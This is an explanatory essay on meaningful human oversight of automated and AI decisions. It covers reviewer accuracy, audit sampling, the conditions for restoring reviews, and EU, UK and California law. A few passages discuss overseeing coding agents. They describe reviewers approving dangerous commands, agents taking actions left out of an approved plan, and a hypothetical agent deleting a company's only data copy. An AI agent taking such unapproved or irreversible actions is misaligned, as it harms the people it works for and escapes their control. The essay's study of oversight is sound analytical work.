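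Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper about manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations. The paper also cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. This is a reason to put the original payslips next to the recommendation, so that an officer can compare them in seconds.

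### Reviewing a plan

A coding agent can show its user a plan before it starts, so the user reviews one document instead of fifty commands. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission requests, but that may be because they prefer another approach rather than because they found a mistake.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether questions help people find mistakes in plans. The researchers gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained an error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if an important step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

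Participants who looked for assumptions accepted faulty plans least often, and those who considered changes to a step accepted them most often. That difference was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. The researchers conclude that asking about assumptions works best. But in their statistical model, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate feedback than no questions. People who answered both sets of questions rated them the most helpful but were not significantly more accurate than the others.

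The experiment had no group that approved single steps, so it can't show whether plans are better to review than steps. Interviews with 12 other participants suggest one advantage of asking about a plan, since the questions led people to read steps they had skipped and to go back to the source text. But questions about a plan can't cover actions the agent may later take that aren't in it. Someone still has to compare the plan with what the agent did, and a program can do part of that by listing the actions missing from the plan.

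### Accountability, rotation and work without the AI

Accountability reduced errors in the later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, but it requires somebody to discover the mistakes, and in most offices the chance of discovery depends on what the reviewer decided. Suppose a supervisor checks half of all overrides, while only 2% of wrongly accepted recommendations ever come to light through complaints. If the blame for a discovered mistake is the same in both cases, a reviewer who thinks only of herself will override when

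p × 0.02 > (1 − p) × 0.50

which means that she must be 96% sure the software is wrong. If the supervisor checks half of the accepted recommendations as well, about 50% is enough. Auditing both kinds of decision at the same rate therefore removes a reason to agree with the software, even if the audit itself finds few errors.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend several other changes but did not test them, including enforced breaks, moving people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI. Mackworth's experiment gives some support to rotating people, but rotation can prevent only the part of the problem caused by long spells of reviewing. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so replacing them with fresh people would not have helped much.

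Regular work without the AI is easier to justify, because it can also serve as the audit. If each of the claims office's ten reviewers decides 30 random unflagged claims a day without seeing the software's answer, together they produce the sample of 300. They also get practice on ordinary claims, which they don't see under exception-only review, and new employees see what a normal claim looks like. The office pays once for all of this, though it still needs someone to settle disagreements between the reviewers and the software.

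### How many clean decisions justify fewer reviews

An organisation can use the same arithmetic to decide when a type of decision no longer needs a reviewer. By Chow's rule, a review is worth its cost when the probability of an error is above *c*/(*dL*), where *c* is the cost of a check, *d* the detection rate and *L* the cost of a wrong decision. The organisation doesn't know that probability, but the rule of three gives an upper limit for it. It can therefore stop reviewing after *n* careful checks without an error if

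3/n < c/(d × L), or equivalently n > 3 × d × L/c

With the bank's figures of €4 for a check and a detection rate of 75%, the requirement depends on the harm:

| Cost of a wrong decision | Highest error rate at which review isn't worth its cost | Checks without an error needed |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 2.7% | 113 |
| €5,000 | 0.11% | 2,813 |
| €1 million | 0.0005% | 562,500 |

If the auditor finds one error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and for two errors it becomes about 6.3. The bank should fix the sample size in advance. If it checks the results every day and stops reviewing the first time they meet the standard, it will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. Testing many types of decision also makes a lucky pass more likely. Among 20 types whose true error rate is exactly at the limit, about one will pass.

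Only careful checks count towards these totals. Suppose one decision in ten is wrong and a reviewer catches 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. She has a 21% chance of approving 113 decisions in a row. A company that took those approvals as proof that the system was accurate could give more freedom to a system that is wrong 10% of the time.

Jarmak proposes widening a coding agent's authority one step at a time within each defined class of actions, without counting evidence from other classes. An agent that has edited 3,000 files correctly would still have to earn permission to delete them. An agent that understands its instructions in one kind of work is likely to understand them in another. But most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its auto mode concerned whether the user had agreed to a dangerous action, and thousands of harmless edits would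 not test that.

Jarmak also keeps a minimum set of actions that always require approval. One reason to do this is that few companies will ever collect the 562,500 careful checks of one type of decision listed in the table's last row. For the most harmful mistakes, a good record therefore can't justify removing the reviewer.

### When to bring the reviews back

An organization should set the rules for restoring reviews before anything goes wrong, because a manager who has just saved 90% of the review time will be tempted to explain away a bad week. A claims office could bring back confirm-each review when errors in the daily sample exceed the limit, when an auditor finds one very serious error, or when the software starts receiving claims unlike those in its record.

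The office usually can't confirm every claim, because it has only about a tenth of the hours needed to check all 10,000 properly. It could confirm each claim in a small class, say 200 dental claims, in about 13 hours. For a larger class, it would have to let the claims wait or bring in more people. An office that has already dismissed half its reviewers has fewer of these choices.

Signs that reviewers are doing badly call for a different response. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They would give reviewers who miss planted cases a break, a different task or retraining. Sending those reviewers every case would only add to their load. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever their employer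 measures. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a file open without reading it.

Reviews should also resume when the model changes, because the old record describes a system that no longer makes the decisions. The new model may be more accurate overall but still make mistakes that the old one never made. It may also report its confidence differently, so that the old threshold flags the wrong cases. The same applies when the instructions or data that the model receives change.

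Starting again would be expensive for a company that gets a new model every few months, and it isn't always necessary. Jarmak recommends comparing systems item by item, which gives a more precise answer than comparing their averages. The claims office could run both models on the same 10,000 past claims. Where the models agree, they are either both right or both wrong. If they disagree on 250 claims, reviewers can check those in about 17 hours and learn how many errors the new model adds and removes.

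This comparison works less well for agents, because one different step changes everything that follows, and the same agent may act differently on a second run. It also can't cover kinds of cases that don't appear in the past claims. The office should therefore audit a larger sample in the first weeks after a change, even if the comparison went well.

### Harm that comes before the audit

All these methods except review before the decision takes effect may catch an error too late to undo the harm. An auditor can correct an underpaid claim by sending the rest of the money, but she can't give a patient back the months in which an insurer wrongly refused treatment or make a leaked password secret again. In such cases an audit helps only the people whom the same fault would have harmed later.

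More auditing shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. If a fault affects every decision and the office checks one in 20 at random, it harms about 20 people on average before anyone notices. That may be acceptable when each loses €40, but not when each loses a chance of recovery. If the first error is a disaster, as when an agent deletes a company's only copy of its data, even a perfect audit the next morning comes too late.

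An organisation can make some harm reversible by adding a delay. An insurer could hold the day's refusals overnight, audit 300 of them and stop the whole batch if the sample looked wrong. Every refused claimant would wait a day longer, but the audit could catch a widespread fault before any refusal took effect. Rare errors could still go undetected, since a sample is no better at finding them before a decision takes effect than after. For single actions that nobody can undo, the remaining choices are to have a careful person approve each one, to block the system from taking them, or to accept the loss.

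## What counts as meaningful oversight

A bank that audits its software well knows roughly how many applications the software wrongly refuses. An applicant who is wrongly refused may still ask whether anyone oversaw the decision about her, and the answer depends on what oversight requires.

### Four conditions

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she has four things:

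- **Causal power**: she can change the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access**: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
- **Self-control**: she can choose a course of action and carry it out.
- **Fitting intentions**: she wants to reduce the risk.

A loan officer can lack any one of these while having the others. If her supervisor automatically reverses every override, her power to override is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". If her screen shows a score but no payslips, she has the authority to help the applicant with the seven-month gap but no reason to think she should. If her work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, she lacks self-control, even though the job is at fault. An officer who overrides the software to refuse applicants of one race lacks only the right intentions.

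Sterz and colleagues treat competence as something that helps a person meet the conditions, so it isn't on the list. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that employers can make suitable intentions more likely by designing motivating jobs.

The conditions are deliberately vague about how much power or knowledge is enough, since a factory robot may need a stop button while a university admissions tool may only need someone who can disregard its advice. This vagueness makes them hard to apply. An overseer has enough knowledge under these conditions if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so whenever an officer misses a wrong refusal, one can say afterwards that she lacked epistemic access. A bank that wants to judge an arrangement in advance has to turn the condition into something it can check, such as which documents the officer sees and how many minutes she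 has to read them.

The definition doesn't require a person to look at every case. Sterz and colleagues list preselecting cases as a way to improve oversight. In their example, a tool sets aside job applicants whom the hiring software has obviously treated fairly, so that the overseer can concentrate on the rest. This works only if the tool doesn't also set aside applicants who were treated unfairly, which is again the problem of flag recall.

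### The right to more than an automated decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) comes closest to a general rule. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

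Article 22's three exceptions allow a company to make an automated decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore permits exception-only review in some circumstances, with a human reviewer available on request.

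Lawyers disagree about whether Article 22 bans other automated decisions or only gives people a right to object to them. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* argues for a ban, because companies could otherwise rely on people not knowing their rights. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the same approach in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, allowing such processing only under the exceptions. If Article 22 gave people only a right to object, a bank could automatically refuse every applicant and review only the refusals that people complained about.

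The word "solely" might let a company avoid Article 22 by having a person give the final approval. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a version of this problem in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerns a woman who failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It disclosed her score and outlined its scoring method, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions.

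The German court that referred the case saw that nobody might owe the loan applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA could say it had made no decision and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by ruling that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making*, the judges saw a risk that companies would get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation.

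So a human decision at the end of the process doesn't necessarily take it outside Article 22. But the CJEU's ruling concerned a score from a separate company, and a court would have to extend its reasoning to cover a bank whose own software recommends refusals. The CJEU also relied on a finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Like a low override rate, that finding doesn't show whether anyone read the files carefully, so a court would need other evidence to find out.

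### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers the design of AI systems as well as individual decisions. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing a person's creditworthiness.

Overseers must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The Act mostly requires that they be able to intervene, so a bank need not have a person review every loan. The rules are stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately verified it.

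Article 14 also requires the system to enable overseers to remain aware of what it calls automation bias, their possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output. Awareness may not be enough, since learning about the bias led Skitka's students to follow fewer wrong prompts but not to notice more of the unannounced events.

As of December 2026, none of this binds a bank yet. An amending law that entered into force in July postponed the duties for high-risk AI, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

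### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR, as amended in 2025, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, a law firm's unofficial copy of the text. Profiling means using software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their finances or reliability. The more a loan decision depends on a credit score, the harder it is for a bank to argue that its loan officer was meaningfully involved.

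The same UK reform made automated decisions easier to justify. Companies can now make most significant decisions automatically if they don't use sensitive data, such as health records, and provide safeguards. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and give her access to human intervention. Like the EU law, the UK law doesn't require a person to review every case.

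The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already written in 2020 that a decision still fell under Article 22 if a human only "rubberstamped" it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reports that the ICO and a European advisory body also warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often. This older guidance has the same weakness as other tests based on override rates, because a careful reviewer will rarely disagree with accurate software. Green objects that an agency that expects many overrides should improve its algorithm or stop using it.

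### California's rules for companies and employers

The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations, which companies must follow from 1 January 2027, define human involvement more precisely. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements resemble causal power and epistemic access. If no reviewer meets them for an important decision, such as one about housing or a job, the company generally has to either let people opt out of the automated process or let them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision. The appeal option means that here too a company can avoid reviewing every case.

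A law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, goes further for people who already have a job. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output. This amounts to confirm-each review of dismissals that rest mainly on software, but no one has to review the employees whom the software doesn't flag.

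National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives an example much like the bank's mistake about parental leave. Software reads timecards and reports that an employee is chronically absent. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the report to dismiss her.

The law doesn't guarantee this result, because it lets the reviewer use either the data behind the software's output or other evidence. If she checks only the timecards, they will confirm that the employee was absent. The corroboration is useful only if it includes something the software didn't take into account. The law also doesn't define "primarily relies", and National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026) predicts that this will lead to litigation.

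Newsom had vetoed a wider bill in 2025. It would also have covered decisions such as hiring and promotion, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reported that he called its restrictions "overly broad" and wanted to see first how well the privacy agency's rules worked. The 2026 law therefore doesn't protect job applicants, though the privacy rules may help them.

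| Law | Must a person review every decision? | Main human role | Applies in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No, if an exception applies | Intervention on request, under the contract and consent exceptions | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, apart from remote identification | Monitoring the system, with power to override or stop it | No |
| UK GDPR after the 2025 reform | No, for most decisions without sensitive data | Intervention on request | Yes |
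| California privacy rules | No | A way to opt out, or an appeal to a person | From January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Yes, for discipline and dismissals based primarily on software | Corroborating the decision | From July 2027 |

### Three refused applicants

Suppose three women apply for the same kind of loan at different banks. Each has a gap in her payslips for parental leave, and each bank's software wrongly refuses her. Anna's bank sends the refusal without flagging it for human review and gives her no way to reach a person. At Beth's bank, an officer checks the refusal for 25 seconds and confirms it. Clara's bank also refuses her automatically, but it tells her why and promises a review within two days by an officer who can read her payslips and reverse the decision.

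| | Anna: no flag | Beth: 25-second check | Clara: prompt appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change her outcome | No reviewer | Yes | Yes, if she appeals |
| Access to the relevant facts | No reviewer | Probably not | Yes, if she appeals |
| Self-control and fitting intentions | No reviewer | Possible, but harder in a hurry | Possible |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Breach, unless a specific law authorises it with other safeguards | Probably treated like Anna's | Met, if an exception applies |
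| EU AI Act, Article 14, once it applies | Depends on oversight of the whole system | Depends on the whole system, but the check adds little | Depends on the whole system |
| UK GDPR | Breach, because the safeguards are missing | Probably a breach | Probably met |
| SB 947, if this were a dismissal based primarily on software | Breach | Unclear | Breach, because nobody corroborated it first |

Nobody oversaw the decision about Anna, but her bank may still oversee its software, for example through an auditor who reads a random sample of refusals and can change the threshold or switch the system off. Sterz and colleagues count adjusting a system's settings as oversight, and the auditor could meet all four of their conditions for the system as a whole. The bank could then truthfully claim that its software is under human oversight, even though nobody had considered Anna's application. Article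 14 mostly covers oversight of the system, whereas Article 22 covers the decision.

Beth's officer has formal authority but probably can't find out in 25 seconds why the payslips stopped. That can be enough time for other files, and may be enough if the applicant is under 18. A legal test based only on time spent would therefore fail some adequate checks, but an employer who allows 25 seconds for every file rules out a proper review of the difficult ones.

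Clara's bank complies best with the law in Europe, provided that she appeals, but its arrangement can help fewer people than Beth's. Green points out that a right to later intervention puts the burden on people whom the decision has already harmed, and that many lack the knowledge or means to use it. Suppose 100 applicants are in her position and 5% of them appeal, the share that Cigna expected. Even if the officer catches every error, only five get their loans. Beth's bank would correct eight errors if its 25-second check caught just 8% of them.

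The comparison changes if more people appeal. The refusal letter from Clara's bank could give the reason as "seven-month employment gap, treated as unemployment", and an applicant who had been on parental leave would know she had grounds to appeal. California's dismissal law requires this kind of disclosure as well as prior review. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and, if she asks, describe the data about her that the software used.

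### Ben Green's argument

Green doubts that better wording can rescue such laws. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. His argument against relying on them can be set out in six steps:

1. Governments use algorithms that make mistakes, treat some groups unfairly or ignore individual circumstances.
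2. Policies permit these algorithms on condition that a person oversees their decisions.
3. People can't reliably provide the oversight that the policies demand.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
5. It reassures officials and the public anyway, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
6. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the leaders and vendors who chose the algorithm to the worker who operates it.

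Green identifies three things that policies expect of meaningful reviewers and argues that none of them reliably helps. Reviewers must be free to override the algorithm, but people often override it when it is right. They must understand it, but explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations. They must weigh all the relevant information themselves, but automation bias persists after training. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were.

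This is good evidence against assuming that oversight works, but it doesn't show that oversight can't work. Green acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors. Sterz and colleagues describe the research as mixed and cite a design in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. The software acts alone if the set has only one answer; otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set. This is a form of exception-only review, and it still lets through a wrong answer when that is the only one in the set.

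Green's example for the fifth step is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and relied on the judges' discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them.

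The court could reply that a score may be useful in general without having affected this defendant's sentence. That would answer the charge of contradiction, but not Green's main complaint that the court used human discretion to settle its doubts about COMPAS without evidence that discretion would correct the errors. Green gives several examples of officials reassuring the public in this way, but the examples can't show how many algorithms governments would have rejected if they couldn't have promised a human reviewer.

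### Proving that the oversight works

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify an algorithm before using it for high-stakes decisions. In a written report, the agency would first assess whether the use is acceptable at all, because no reviewer can fix an algorithm that violates people's rights. It would then assess how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

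Green would let a trustworthy algorithm decide mostly or entirely by itself when the decision needs little discretion, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse. His framework can therefore support reviewing only the exceptions. When the decision needs much discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, he would have people decide without it. In the other two cases, he would leave the decision to people alone unless research showed that the algorithm helped them.

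Under Green's proposal, an agency that wanted people to work with an algorithm would have to test them together. It would start with cheap online experiments on members of the public, then test the professionals who would do the job. If the results suggested that people could perform the oversight and that decisions improved, the agency would publish its report for democratic approval. Green's model for local government is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring how people used the algorithm after adopting it.

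A short experiment could still be misleading. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that when software gave people direct answers, they tended to rely on it more over time and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. He recommends testing whether reviewers can detect failures after repeated exposure. Random audits and planted errors could provide this evidence once a system is in use.

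Few of the arrangements in use today would meet Green's standard. A small agency might struggle to pay for two rounds of experiments. It might also reasonably ask why it must prove that reviewers improve an algorithm's decisions when it never had to prove that its officials decided well without one. But the experiments would also measure how well officials decide without an algorithm if they included a group working alone.

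### Does imperfect review still help?

One reply to Green is that unreliable oversight can still be worth having. The bank's officer corrects 135 of the software's 300 monthly errors, and the applicants in those cases are better off as a result. If he seldom reverses a correct decision, removing him because he misses the other 165 errors would make things worse.

Green doesn't propose to remove the reviewer and leave the algorithm in charge, so the fair comparison also includes officials who work without the software. Suppose that officers alone would get 5% of 10,000 applications wrong, and that review catches 45% of the software's errors without adding any:

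| | Errors by officers alone | Errors by software alone | Errors by software with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that is wrong 3% of the time | 500 | 300 | 165 |
| Software that is wrong 12% of the time | 500 | 1,200 | 660 |

The reply succeeds for the better software. With the worse software, the review looks more impressive because it corrects 540 mistakes a month, but applicants would be better off if the bank had never bought the system. The danger in Green's fifth step is that a manager could cite those 540 corrections as proof of effective oversight even though the system causes 160 extra errors.

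Green also argues that even perfect review wouldn't remove every objection. If facial recognition or predictive policing is unjust even when accurate, a better reviewer only makes the practice harder to oppose. Someone who thinks the practice is legitimate has no reason to accept this part of his argument. Their disagreement is about what the police should be allowed to do, which experiments on reviewers can't settle.

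### Is a person owed a human decision?

Another reply is that people may be entitled to a human decision whether or not it is more accurate. Credit scoring assigns an applicant to a group of people with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. She may feel that the bank has judged the group rather than her. Green cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethical and contextual questions. He also cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm.

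This claim is stronger for some decisions than others. Checking whether an applicant has reached the legal age needs no moral judgement, and she loses little if a computer does it. But deciding whether a parent should keep custody of a child involves conflicting values that can't be settled by a score. Green mentions the legal scholar Aziz Huq as a reason to doubt that people should have a general right to a human decision. An applicant might also prefer software that is wrong 3% of the time to an officer who is wrong 5% of the time, especially if she fears the officer is prejudiced.

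This reply gives little support to the policies that Green criticises. If Beth has a right to have someone consider her circumstances, 25 seconds of an officer's time doesn't satisfy it. A right to a human decision requires a careful review beforehand or at least a real hearing afterwards. Clara can have a hearing if she wants one, which is enough if the right is only to be able to reach a person rather than to have a person make the decision.

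### The moral crumple zone

Green's sixth step draws on work by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who in 2019 described the human operator of an automated system as a **moral crumple zone**. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

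Green describes how Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a mistaken facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators. The chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective and his commanding officer faced discipline.

With such a system, even fairly good investigators would leave many innocent people under suspicion. Of 100 matches, 96 would be wrong. If investigators caught 75% of those, 24 wrong matches would remain, alongside at most four correct ones. The chief who decided to use the system and the companies that decided to sell it could have prevented all 24.

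That doesn't make the detective blameless, and Green agrees that the investigation should have been more thorough. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for something if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are three of their four conditions for effective oversight. Several people can meet these three conditions for the same harm, so the detective could be responsible for a careless investigation and the chief for adopting a system he knew to be unreliable. The detective becomes a crumple zone when people treat him as solely responsible.

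Beth's officer is a clearer case because she couldn't have learned about the parental leave in 25 seconds. On this account, she isn't morally responsible for missing it, although her name is on the refusal. But she knows that she approves files she hasn't read. A Cigna doctor who signed fifty denials in ten seconds knew this too. Even if such reviewers aren't to blame for each mistake, they may bear some responsibility for agreeing to sign, depending on whether they could have refused.

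Exception-only review makes this kind of blame-shifting harder in one respect. No officer signed Anna's refusal, so her bank can't blame one, and the obvious people to question are those who chose the software and set its threshold. The bank may still blame the vendor's model, while the vendor blames the bank's settings. California's dismissal law avoids some of this by placing the duties and the $500 penalty for each violation on the employer. Once an employee shows that the employer used an automated system in disciplining her, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice.
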